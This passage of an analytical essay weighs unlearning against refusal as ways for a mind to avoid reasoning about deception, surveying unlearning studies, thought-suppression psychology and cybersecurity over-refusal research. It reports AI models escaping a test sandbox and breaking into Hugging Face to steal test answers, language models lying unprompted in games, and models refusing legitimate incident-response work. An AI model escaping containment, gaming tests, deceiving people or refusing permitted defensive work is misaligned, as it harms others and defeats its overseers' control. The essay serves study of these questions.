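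In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the spread using ordinary Wikipedia passages instead of hazardous material. They sorted the passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. After a model had unlearned one set, they measured its perplexity on that set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text.

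They used gradient ascent with no retain term, so the result is close to a worst case. In Llama-3.1-8B, average perplexity rose to 5.20 times its old value on the forget set, 3.80 times on the same topic and 2.42 times on the other topics. To express how much of the damage leaks out of the forget set, Su and colleagues define a collateral ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\ \text{on other text}}{\ln(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\ \text{on the forget set}}.$$

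A ratio of 0 means that nothing leaked, and a ratio of 1 means that the other text suffered as much as the target. The logarithm turns perplexity back into average loss per token, which is the quantity that gradient ascent pushes up. The averages above give

$$\rho_{\text{same topic}} \approx \frac{\ln 3.80}{\ln 5.20} \approx 0.81, \qquad \rho_{\text{other topics}} \approx \frac{\ln 2.42}{\ln 5.20} \approx 0.54.$$

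By this measure, the damage on passages about unrelated topics was more than half the damage on the passages the model was supposed to forget. Calculating the ratio for each run and then averaging could give somewhat different figures.

The damage spread less when measured by multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics. The loss on other topics was about 31 percent of the loss on the target, compared with 54 percent by perplexity. Perplexity also rises when a model gets worse at the style and phrasing of a text, so gradient ascent may have hurt the model's fluency in encyclopaedia prose more than its knowledge. It didn't remove much of the target knowledge either. Perplexity on the forget set rose about fivefold, but the model still answered 52 percent of the questions about it correctly,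 down from 61 percent.

Su and colleagues also tried two gentler methods. One borrows from preference training and treats the forget set as answers to avoid, and the other trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. Both did far less damage, but they also caused less forgetting, raising perplexity on the forget set to only 1.05 to 1.65 times its old value. Testing whether a gentler method is more selective would require comparing the methods at equal levels of forgetting. For every method and model, the layers ranked in the same order, from the most damage on the forget set to the least on other topics.

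Some of the damage can be predicted before anything is removed. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to estimate the collateral ratio for gradient ascent on Llama from features of the texts. The best model explained about 82 percent of the variation on topics left out of its training. The most useful features described how the forget set related to the other text, such as how similar the two were in meaning. A mind considering an excision could in principle use such a forecast to decide which knowledge to check first, but the forecast would have to cover skills as well as passages of text.

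### Losses that standard tests miss

A developer who tests an unlearned model only on benchmarks may miss losses of knowledge that the benchmarks don't cover. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for these losses. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer is not in the forget set.

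The researchers looked for damage in two ways. To test "adjacent" knowledge, they had a language model take keywords from the forget set and write harmless questions around them. If the forget set described mixing two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. To test "latent" knowledge, they trained another model by trial and error to write questions, rewarding it whenever the unlearned model answered poorly. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually meant the answer was unfinished or meaningless.

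After RMU removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU score fell from 58.5 to 57.4 percent. But 45.7 percent of its answers to the adjacent questions now got the lowest grade, when none had before. The edited model could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. On the latent questions, 98.7 percent of answers got the lowest grade, but Ko and colleagues kept these 75 questions because the model had failed on questions like them. That figure therefore shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but it does not measure how common they are. The 45.7 percent is better evidence of how common failures are, because Ko and colleagues wrote the adjacent questions without looking at how the edited model behaved.

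Part of the discrepancy with MMLU probably comes from its multiple-choice format. A model can choose the right letter from four options and still be unable to write a paragraph on the subject. Three methods related to gradient ascent left similar gaps in another model after it had unlearned just 50 harmful exchanges on topics such as drugs and weapons. Its answers to between 32 and 75 percent of adjacent questions got the lowest grade, while its MMLU score fell by at most about two points.

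The holes were hard to patch. Ko and colleagues trained an unlearned model on the questions it had failed. One version of this training repaired all the adjacent failures but brought back harmful answers in 10 percent of cases, and a new search found other questions on which 65.5 percent of the answers were useless. Another version left fewer new holes but brought back 90 percent of the harmful answers. Ko and colleagues also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the beginning. Over three rounds, the failure rate on adjacent questions went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6, and each round produced new latent holes. The harmful answers did not return in any round, but protecting one sample of harmless knowledge did not reliably protect the rest.

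Unlearning may also leave knowledge holes in models that process images. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons could make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, though nobody seems to have tested this yet.

### Whether the damage is a fault of the methods

One reply is that the methods are crude, and that a more precise one would remove little besides the target. Sondej and Yang make the best case for this. They attribute the damage to unlearning whatever is active when a model recalls a fact, most of which isn't specific to that fact.

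Suppose, as a toy example, that the activation for "The capital of France is" is $(10, 1, 0)$ and the activation for the same sentence about Spain is $(10, 0, 1)$. The first number stands for everything the sentences share, and the other two for France and Spain. The cosine between the activations is $100/101 \approx 0.99$, so an edit that responds to one will respond to the other. Removing the first number from both leaves $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are at right angles.

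Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, does this on a large scale. A change to a layer's weights is a product of two things: the activation $a$ that enters the layer, and the gradient $g$ that comes back from the loss. The method finds the directions along which activations vary most across the training texts, on the assumption that common directions are irrelevant to any single fact. It subtracts the average activation and 24 such directions from $a$, does the same with 36 directions for $g$, and computes the change in the weights from the remainders:

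$$\Delta W \propto g_{\text{rest}}\, a_{\text{rest}}^{\top}.$$

The method removes whole directions rather than single neurons because, through superposition, each neuron can take part in several features at once. It also changes the loss, so that training pushes the outputs of certain early layers away from their original values instead of making the answer less likely.

Sondej and Yang used it to remove hazardous facts from Llama-3.1-8B, stopping as soon as the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1 percent. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on 80 percent of the hazardous facts, and tested it on the other 20 percent. The lasting drop in accuracy was 80 times as large as with the best older method for biology, and 30 times as large for computer security. They allowed the older methods to raise the loss on ordinary text 30 times as much, because under the 0.1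 percent limit none of them lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

The multiples are so large partly because the older methods achieved so little. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so a drop 80 times as large means the older method's lasting drop was at most 1.25 points. Even so, the new method did remove knowledge with little measured damage, and the removal held up well against an attempt to undo it.

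In 50 unlearning runs with a range of settings, whatever the model forgot before its general performance had dropped by 0.1 percent stayed forgotten after an attack, but the attack could mostly undo what it forgot later. Sondej and Yang argue that older methods fail because they damage shared representations, which training on any related text can restore. On this account, collateral loss and shallow removal have the same cause, since damaging the representations a fact shares with other knowledge harms that knowledge and leaves the fact itself in place.

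A model may also fail to relearn a forgotten fact because it has become bad at learning anything, as Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage*. No test of existing knowledge would detect this collateral loss. Some defences encourage it by penalising every change that later training makes to the model, useful or not. When the researchers penalised only the changes that the defence itself added, accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points on average and harmless fine-tuning restored less of the forgotten knowledge. So resisting relearning need not conflict with learning new tasks, but a developer has to test for both.

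There are two reasons to doubt that Sondej and Yang's result would hold for a whole domain. First, they reported results on only 112 questions about biology and 165 about computer security, picked partly because the answers were short, and trained on three simple sentences for each fact. They expect full safety in these fields to require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, for which good training text doesn't exist. Second, the 0.1 percent limit is an average over ordinary text, and an average can hide losses like the holes Ko and colleagues describe.

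The second problem is that the method treats whatever is common as irrelevant. This is sensible for the details of a virus, which few texts mention. Sondej and Yang note that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the representations behind them are common across texts. The method would then protect much of what it was supposed to remove. Atil and colleagues had a related difficulty with toxic language. An objective designed for hazardous facts reduced it by only 2 or 3 percent, while targeting a separate direction in each of several layers reduced it by 6 to 24 percent.

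In one of their less successful attempts, Sondej and Yang trained the model only to lower its score for the hazardous answer. The model stopped producing the answer but could still pick it out from a list. They count this against the approach because it suggests that the removal may fail to generalise in other ways too. But a mind that wants to keep its defences would hope for roughly this result, losing the ability to come up with an attack while still being able to recognise one.

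Ronchetti's Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (2026) singles out harmless knowledge close to the target and protects it, whereas Sondej and Yang filter out what is common. Ronchetti's method edits a model only at right angles to the directions the model uses for harmless questions. Those questions come from ConceptGuard, a benchmark of 2,595 pairs, each matching a hazardous request with a harmless one from the same field. Ronchetti held back 519 pairs for testing.

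If the columns of $V$ are the protected directions, the edit multiplies every change to the weights by $P = I - VV^{\top}$. For any activation $h$ that lies entirely within those directions, $VV^{\top}h = h$, so $Ph = 0$ and the change has no effect on it. The protected directions cover at least 95 percent of the squared length of the harmless activations, and the edit can still affect the remainder. Under this constraint, the main version of the method uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on hazardous text, up to a cap.

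The table gives results for four models with 3 to 4 billion weights, before and after the edit. All figures are percentages, and guessing would get 25 percent of the questions right.

| Model | Complied with hazardous requests | Hazardous questions right | General questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
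| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Compliance with the matched harmless requests stayed above 99 percent in every model. But this measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, right or wrong, so it would not detect the useless answers that Ko and colleagues found.

The edit removed little hazardous knowledge from Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM3 (middle column). Qwen's accuracy was 24.3 points above guessing before the edit and 23.0 points above it afterwards, so about 95 percent of the measured knowledge survived. Gemma and SmolLM3 lost even less. Granite lost about 77 percent of its margin over guessing on hazardous questions, but it also lost about 73 percent of its margin on general questions, so the edit was hardly selective. Protecting more directions restored some of Granite's general knowledge, but also some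 of its hazardous knowledge.

A second version of the method, which edits the weights in one step without training, also lowered general accuracy wherever it substantially lowered hazardous accuracy. The models were small, and Ronchetti did not compare the method directly with RMU, so the results don't rule out a better compromise with larger models or other methods.

Older methods did much of their damage because they were crude, and Sondej and Yang show that a careful method can remove a few hundred facts cleanly. Ronchetti does not show the same for a whole field because, as Ronchetti concedes, the edit mainly steers models towards refusing and leaves the hazardous facts in place. This would also explain the results for SmolLM3, which almost never refused a hazardous request before or after the edit. Qwen already refused often and did so nearly always after the edit, but it could still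 pick out the hazardous answer almost as well as before.

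## When the capacity remains but is not used

Unlearning damages related knowledge because it changes the parts of a mind that hold that knowledge. Refusal and avoidance change only how the mind uses those parts, so they should do much less damage. But both need a filter to stop certain thoughts or requests, and a filter can stop reasoning about deception only if it can detect that reasoning. Similarly, people practising Orwell's crimestop must recognise a disloyal thought before they can avoid it.

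A filter with a detailed understanding of deception would be accurate, but the mind would still hold that understanding, confined to one part. A cruder filter, such as a list of suspicious words, needs much less understanding but stops many harmless thoughts and misses some harmful ones.

### Suppressing thoughts in people

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked students to speak their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever one came to mind. The students still thought of the bear, and when the researchers then told them to think of it, they did so more often than students who had been free to think of it from the start. This increase became known as the rebound effect.

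Wegner's *Ironic Processes of Mental Control* (1994) explains failures to suppress a thought with two mental processes. One deliberately looks for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other checks for the unwanted thought, mostly outside awareness and with little effort. To check for thoughts of a white bear, it has to keep some idea of a white bear ready. When the person is tired or distracted, the search weakens while the checking continues, so the bear comes to mind more easily. If Wegner is right, a mind that avoids thinking about deception will be worst at avoiding those thoughts under pressure, when deceiving someone may also be most tempting.

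Suppression can also harm memories unrelated to the unwanted thought. Hulbert, Henson and Anderson (2016), in *Inducing Amnesia through Systemic Suppression*, taught people word pairs until the first word brought the second to mind. They then showed the first word again, sometimes asking people to recall the second and sometimes asking them to keep it out of mind. Between these trials, people saw pictures of objects in unlikely places, such as a peacock in a car park, and imagined how each object had got there.

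People later remembered fewer of the objects that had appeared close to when they tried to suppress a memory. The researchers call this an amnesic shadow. It grew with the amount of suppression and practice. Lower activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new memories, also predicted it. The researchers conclude that people stop an unwanted memory by quietening the whole hippocampus, which then stores less of whatever else is happening.

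Unlearning usually puts the knowledge closest in meaning to the target most at risk, whereas the amnesic shadow affects memories of whatever happens around the time of the suppression. If something similar happened in a mind that avoids thinking about deception, that mind might remember little of the occasions when the subject came up, including attempts to deceive it. This would weaken its defences even though its ability to reason about deception was intact. But the experiments concern new memories in human brains, and a mind built differently might have no such shadow.

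Suppressed thoughts don't always rebound. In *Improving Mental Health by Training the Suppression of Unwanted Thoughts* (2023), Mamat and Anderson trained 120 adults in 16 countries online for three days during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person saw reminders of events and tried not to imagine them. Some practised on fears about their own future, and others on neutral events. The suppressed fears did not come back more strongly. People remembered less about them and found them less vivid and less upsetting.

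The results may differ partly because the tasks did. Wegner's students had to watch for the thought of the bear themselves, with no cue that it was coming. Mamat and Anderson's participants saw a reminder and only had to block what usually followed it. Watching for reminders seems easier than watching for the thought itself, but reminders also turn up when there is nothing to block, so a mind that stopped thinking whenever it met the word "lie" would have trouble following a detective novel.

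Mamat and Anderson's result also suggests that avoidance can eventually cause some memory loss, since people forgot some of what they had practised not imagining. But forgetting the details of a feared event is very different from losing the ability to imagine such events.

### Requests that resemble attacks

A language model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a test for this, *XSTest*, from safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

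Computer security is a hard case because defenders have to discuss attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They count every request as legitimate because the organisers authorise the contest. Three models from 2024 refused 291 requests overall, or 12.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent.

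The researchers also marked each request that contained one of eleven attack terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and each one that mentioned permission or a defensive role (for example, "I'm on the blue team"). The table shows how often the models refused.

| Kind of request | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| With an attack term | 30.5 |
| Without an attack term | 11.2 |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8 |
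| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6 |
| With an attack term and a sign of authorisation | 50.0 |
| With an attack term but no sign of authorisation | 28.7 |
| System hardening (making a system's settings safer) | 43.8 |
| Malware analysis | 34.3 |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7 |
| Incident response | 18.9 |
| Log analysis | 0 |

The models refused requests containing any of the eleven attack terms 2.72 times as often as other requests. But the percentages imply that only about 5 percent of requests, roughly 120, contained one. About 250 of the 291 refusals must therefore have had some other cause, since those requests contained none of the terms.

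Campbell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only attack terms and signs of authorisation scored 0.57. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, scored 0.83. The researchers infer that the models refuse requests whose meaning is close to something harmful. This is plausible, but the low score is weak evidence that attack terms don't matter, because most requests contained none, so the terms could not help much with prediction.

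The results for authorisation seem perverse, since a defender who mentions having permission ought to get more help. The researchers suggest that models have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them up. Bayes' rule shows when this distrust would be reasonable:

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{defender}\mid\text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{attacker})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{defender})}\times\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}.$$

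If 20 percent of attackers claim permission but only 5 percent of defenders do, a claim multiplies the odds that the person is an attacker by four. Real defenders may well mention permission rarely, since only about 6 percent of requests in the contest contained any sign of it. Nobody knows the figure for attackers, so the models could be right or wrong to treat a claim as suspicious. Either way, a claim is poor proof of permission because anyone can type one.

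To test whether the claims caused refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite the requests without those claims. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This is better evidence than the comparison between different requests, although rewriting can change more than the claims. In the paper's example, a student asks for a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused the original request but helped after the rewrite, which changed "competition try-out" to "challenge" and the stated purpose to improving "our skills". The program is also an attack tool, so some refusals in the study may not have been mistakes.

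### How far to trust the contest figures

The other comparisons are correlational. Students probably used attack terms in requests that were riskier in other ways too, so the 2.72 ratio reflects both the words and the tasks. The 50 percent figure for requests with both an attack term and a sign of authorisation appears to come from only about ten requests. The rates for particular tasks may also come from small groups. The four highest are all well above the overall average, so most requests must have been of other kinds.

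Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help" and "potentially dangerous". When people checked 200 of the answers, they counted 35 percent as refusals, while the search counted 50 percent. If the same ratio held for all the answers, the overall refusal rate would be about 8.5 percent instead of 12.2 percent. The error could also be larger for some tasks than for others. For example, a helpful answer about hardening a system may well warn that a setting is potentially dangerous, and the search would count it as a refusal.

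The study was meant to compare each team's refusal rate with its score in the contest, but it reports no result. It shows that the models withheld some help, but not whether this made anyone's defence worse. A student who is refused can rephrase the request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues expect more harm when an AI agent defends a system alone, because it might meet a refusal, leave the system exposed and still report that it had finished.

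All three models are now two years old, and the evidence on newer ones is mostly single cases. The Context (2026) relays a complaint by the security researcher Matt Suiche about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger its safeguards, which seemed to react to any word connected with cybersecurity. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Fable 5 wouldn't proofread the article and handed the task to a less capable model. These cases show that over-refusal still happens, but not whether it has become more or less common since 2024.

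### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 over-refusal hindered Hugging Face's response to a real attack. The company runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent broke into its systems and took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face's own AI tools detected signs of the intrusion. Its security team then had to work out what the agent had done, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which actions were decoys.

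Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried commercial models hosted by their providers. The job involved sending these models real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the channel through which the agent controlled its tools, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. This meant that no provider could block the work, and the stolen credentials never left Hugging Face's systems.

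With GLM-5.2, the team analysed over 17,000 logged events in hours, which it says would usually take days. Part of the work was to decode messages that the attacking agent had compressed and scrambled. noze reports that the team recovered four times as many secrets after reproducing the scrambling key as it had with a simple search of the logs. A model that declines to study how an attack works can't do this part of the investigation.

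Hugging Face at first didn't say which models had failed, but in a later technical report it named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It is less clear how much the refusals harmed the defence. The team lost some time changing models, but the disclosure doesn't give the amount, and the refusals affected the investigation rather than the detection of the attack. A company without the machines or staff to run a large model might have lost much more.

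The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had been testing how well they could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and switched off the separate filters it uses in its products. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. So the attacker worked without the restrictions that the defenders met, for the unusual reason that its developer had deliberately relaxed them.

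Hugging Face wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his complaint matches the team's experience. Willison thinks restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe.

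But the same incident is evidence for safeguards, because the attack came from models running with fewer of them. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger protections during testing. Hugging Face's experience supports finding a better way to tell defenders from attackers, but it gives little reason to think that everyone would be safer if the models helped anyone who asked.

### Whether the model or a separate filter did the blocking

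A hosted model can be trained to decline a request, or a separate program can block the request. In the second case, the model might provide the requested help if the filter were removed. Hugging Face's disclosure says only that the providers' "safety guardrails" blocked the requests, which could mean either.

For Fable, a separate filter is the more likely explanation. Anthropic re-released the model on 30 June, nine days before the attack began, after the US government had lifted export controls on it. The company said then that it used classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor interactions for potentially harmful security tasks. According to The Stack, Anthropic admitted that it had "deliberately" set them to react to some requests that were probably harmless, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to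 The Context.

Hugging Face reported refusals from Opus too. No public account shows whether those came from the model or from a filter, or which of the two stopped each of the requests to Fable.

Anthropic's explanation shows that some over-refusal was a choice and not a failure to understand the requests. A developer that fears a single serious attack may accept many mistaken refusals to prevent it. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with malicious code, and 10 are attackers while the other 990 are defenders. A filter that stops 9 of the attackers and a fifth of the defenders will stop 198 defenders. Making the filter less sensitive would lower that number but would usually let more attackers through.

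A better filter could improve this trade-off, but only up to a point. When an attacker and a defender send identical text, a filter that uses only the text has to treat them alike, however accurately it detects attacks. To tell them apart, it needs other information, such as proof of who is asking. A filter inside a single mind may have an advantage, because it could also use information about why the mind wants to think about deception.

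### Why refusal can be reversed in time

The models that Hugging Face couldn't use still had the capacity it needed. OpenAI's test shows how much capacity a safeguard can hide. OpenAI expected its safeguards to hide its models' skills, so to measure those skills, it made the models less likely to refuse and left its product filters off. The models then broke into another company, work that the same line of models normally declines.

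The provider can therefore restore access to the capacity quickly. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders more access, and by helping Hugging Face's teams use OpenAI's models to improve their defences. Anthropic could make its classifiers less sensitive without retraining Fable. Sometimes users can get around the problem themselves by rewriting their requests, as in the student contest.

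None of these remedies is available if excision has worked. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, for example, resisted long attempts to teach them the missing biology. A defender with a model like that would have to teach it the subject during an attack, or supply the right documents and hope it could reason from them. Many unlearning methods are easier to undo, mostly because they don't remove the knowledge. Reversing even those requires the right training data and access to the weights, which Hugging Face's team had for GLM-5.2 but not for Opus or Fable.

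Refusal is also easier to notice than excision. When a model says that it won't analyse a piece of code, the defender knows to look elsewhere. A model that has had the subject removed may instead give a confident but useless answer, which would not show up in a simple count of refusals. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026) reports that David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, suggests that security teams measure how often their models refuse legitimate work and automatically send the refused requests to a backup model they control.

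An attacker may be able to exploit a filter, though. Cisco Talos warns that an adversary could, by accident or on purpose, derail an investigation by triggering the defender's guardrails. For example, an attacker might fill files with alarming text so that the defender's model declines to read them. A mind that avoids a subject has the same weakness if other people know what it avoids. Someone could design a fraud that the mind can't examine closely without thinking about that subject.

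Refusal would do little to reassure the mind's partners because it is easy to reverse. The mind could drop its policy to deceive them as well as to defend itself, and someone might trick it into dropping the policy by staging an emergency.

### Whether learning to refuse weakens reasoning in general

Lifting a refusal fully restores a mind only if learning to refuse did no damage elsewhere. One way to check is to remove refusal and see whether anything else improves. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 13 open models of up to 72 billion weights. They found a single direction in each model's activations that largely controlled refusal. When they deleted it, the models rarely refused harmful requests. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed about the same, but scores on a test of common misconceptions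 fell. Reblitz-Richardson's more recent work on moral judgement in OLMo-3 fits this pattern.

These results suggest that refusal itself doesn't interfere with reasoning on ordinary questions. The training could still have damaged something else in the weights, because deleting one direction would not repair that damage. Testing for it requires scores from before and after the training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives these for a whole programme of training on human feedback, which included refusal. The model averaged 73.7 percent on a set of exams before the programme and 74.0 percent after it.

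Reasoning models seem easier to harm. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tried two ways of training such a model to refuse harmful requests. Training on examples with a single short thought before each refusal made the model very safe, but lowered its average accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31 points. Training on examples with fuller reasoning lowered accuracy by about 7 points, but the model answered many more harmful requests. The short examples probably taught the model to stop thinking early, even on mathematics problems.

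Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller loss of reasoning ability in *STAR-1*. They selected 1,000 examples in which the model reasons about a safety policy before it decides how to respond. Training on these made a range of reasoning models about 40 percent safer on average across four tests, and lowered their reasoning ability by an average of 1.1 percent. So teaching a model to refuse need not cause a large loss, and how the examples teach it to refuse probably matters more than the fact that it refuses.

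Both studies used open models from 2025 and added the safety training after the models had learned to reason. Developers of the leading models in 2026 can mix safety training with reasoning training and correct any harm along the way, so their models may lose even less reasoning ability. The OpenAI models in the July incident could plan and carry out an attack over several days, so safety training probably hadn't seriously weakened their reasoning. But OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test, and it hasn't said whether it undid some of their safety training or never gave them that training.

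## The dual-use argument, premise by premise

If a model refuses to examine an attack, its user can lift the refusal or switch to another model. A mind that has excised the subject has nothing to lift. According to the dual-use argument, such a mind has given up its defence along with its means of attack, because both use the same reasoning. The argument has five steps:

1. Others will use the prohibited reasoning against the mind.
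2. To defend itself, the mind must recognise that reasoning, including in new forms.
3. To recognise new forms, it must model the reasoning behind them.
4. Modelling the reasoning draws on the same capacity as engaging in it.
5. Excision removes that capacity, so the mind cannot defend itself.

Recognition comes in three grades. For example, a dishonest dealer might offer the mind a painting with ownership papers. At the first grade, the mind notices that something belongs to the target domain, which here means suspecting fraud. At the second, it tells the kinds apart. It works out whether the dealer forged the papers or attached genuine ones to a copy, since an archivist could expose forged papers and a chemist could expose a copy. At the third, it predicts the next step and counters it. It foresees that the dealer, when pressed, will recommend an "independent" expert who is in on the fraud,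 and it finds a different expert first.

Step 1 needs no recognition, since it concerns only what others do. Step 2 needs only noticing if the mind can walk away from a suspicious deal, but needs prediction if the mind has to stay and outmanoeuvre the dealer. Steps 3 and 4 are most convincing for prediction and least convincing for noticing. Step 5, that the mind loses every defence, follows only if steps 3 and 4 hold for all three grades.

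### Whether defence requires recognition

Step 1 is hard to dispute for any mind that deals with others. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models play two-player games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The models could first send the other player a message in their own words. All 18 misrepresented their moves in at least some conditions without being told to, and they generally did so more when it benefited them.

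How much this matters depends on the stakes. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) cites observational studies in which most everyday lies were unplanned and had little consequence. A mind that controls money or computer systems will probably face more serious lies.

Step 2 is weaker, because some defences work even when nobody recognises the deception. A buyer who sends every painting to a laboratory and always rings the archive that supposedly issued the papers will catch some frauds without suspecting them. These checks can also stop a new trick, provided it has to pass them. But somebody has to choose the checks, and choosing them well means asking what a cheat would try. Once forgers learn that the laboratory tests the paint, they will buy old paint, and the buyer will need a new check.

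General suspicion also gives some protection. Tang and Khanna saw this in QwQ-32B, one of the two models they trained to stop deceiving under pressure. On questions the model couldn't answer by itself, it accepted a user's false suggestion 58 percent of the time before the training and 4 percent after. But it also accepted correct suggestions less often, down from 82 percent to 30. Tang and Khanna argue that the model couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones on these questions and had just become less willing to defer.

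### Detection by signature

The simplest malware scanners are a counterexample to step 3, at least for attacks seen before. A scanner compares every file with a list of signatures, such as file names, sequences of bytes or hashes. A hash is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing a single byte almost always changes it. The scanner works without a model of what the program does or why anyone wrote it. It can also tell kinds of malware apart, because each signature comes with a name, and it can respond by a fixed rule such as isolating the file.

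Signatures match surface features, so an attacker can evade them by changing one byte to get a new hash, or by rewriting the program to avoid a known sequence. Signatures can also raise false alarms. *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (Mink, 2009), a German dissertation comparing ways to teach computer security, describes a test in which students had to secure a computer. One of the planted problems was a fake rootkit (a rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence). The fake was a file named "Arobia", a name associated with a real rootkit, and a scanner reported that rootkit because it found the file. The students had to look inside the file to see that the alarm was false.

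A mind could likewise keep a list of known scams after giving up its reasoning about deception. It would recognise a letter from a prince who needs help moving his fortune, but it might miss the same scheme when a supposed long-lost cousin needs help moving cryptocurrency. A more abstract signature, such as a request for a small payment now in return for a much larger one later, would catch both, but it would also flag an honest offer of life insurance. To tell the scams from the honest offer, the mind would have to work out what the other person is trying to achieve, which is the kind of modelling described in step 3.

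When new malware appears, an analyst usually works out what it does before choosing the features for its signature. A scanner can therefore detect malware without understanding it partly because an analyst understood it first. A mind without the target reasoning could also rely on someone else's understanding, but it would have to wait for each update and trust whoever supplied it.

Some signatures do carry over to new forms. *Rift* (2026) tested whether lying leaves a mark in a language model's activations. In a bluffing game, the model knew the answer to a question and had to come up with its own lie to make the user believe something false and win. The researchers used only facts that the model knew and chose to lie about, which left 24 for Qwen-7B and 11 for Phi-3. For every fact, a single measurement of the activations was higher when the model lied than when it helped a teammate with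 it. Telling the model to hide the deception did not make it harder to detect.

These lies were new, and the detector worked without an account of the model's reasons. That counts against step 3, though the evidence is limited to 35 lies from two small models. The method also requires access to the liar's activations, which a mind seldom has when it deals with people or with another company's AI. It can identify a lie, but not what the liar wants or will try next.

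Step 3 is therefore false for noticing, at least in some settings, and for telling familiar kinds apart. It is much more plausible for prediction. A mind can predict a routine scam from earlier cases, but if the scammer improvises, the mind needs some way to work out which moves would serve the scammer's aims.

### Simulation theory and theory-theory

Step 4 depends on how mindreading works, the everyday ability to tell what other people believe, want and intend. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about this. According to simulation theory, you imagine yourself in the other person's position and attribute the thoughts and desires you would have there to them. To guess where a forger took shortcuts, you pretend that you need forged papers and notice which details you would be tempted to skip. According to theory-theory, you apply general knowledge about minds, without having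 to imagine being the other person. You might know that forgers tend to copy a genuine document and change as little as possible, and infer from this where to look.

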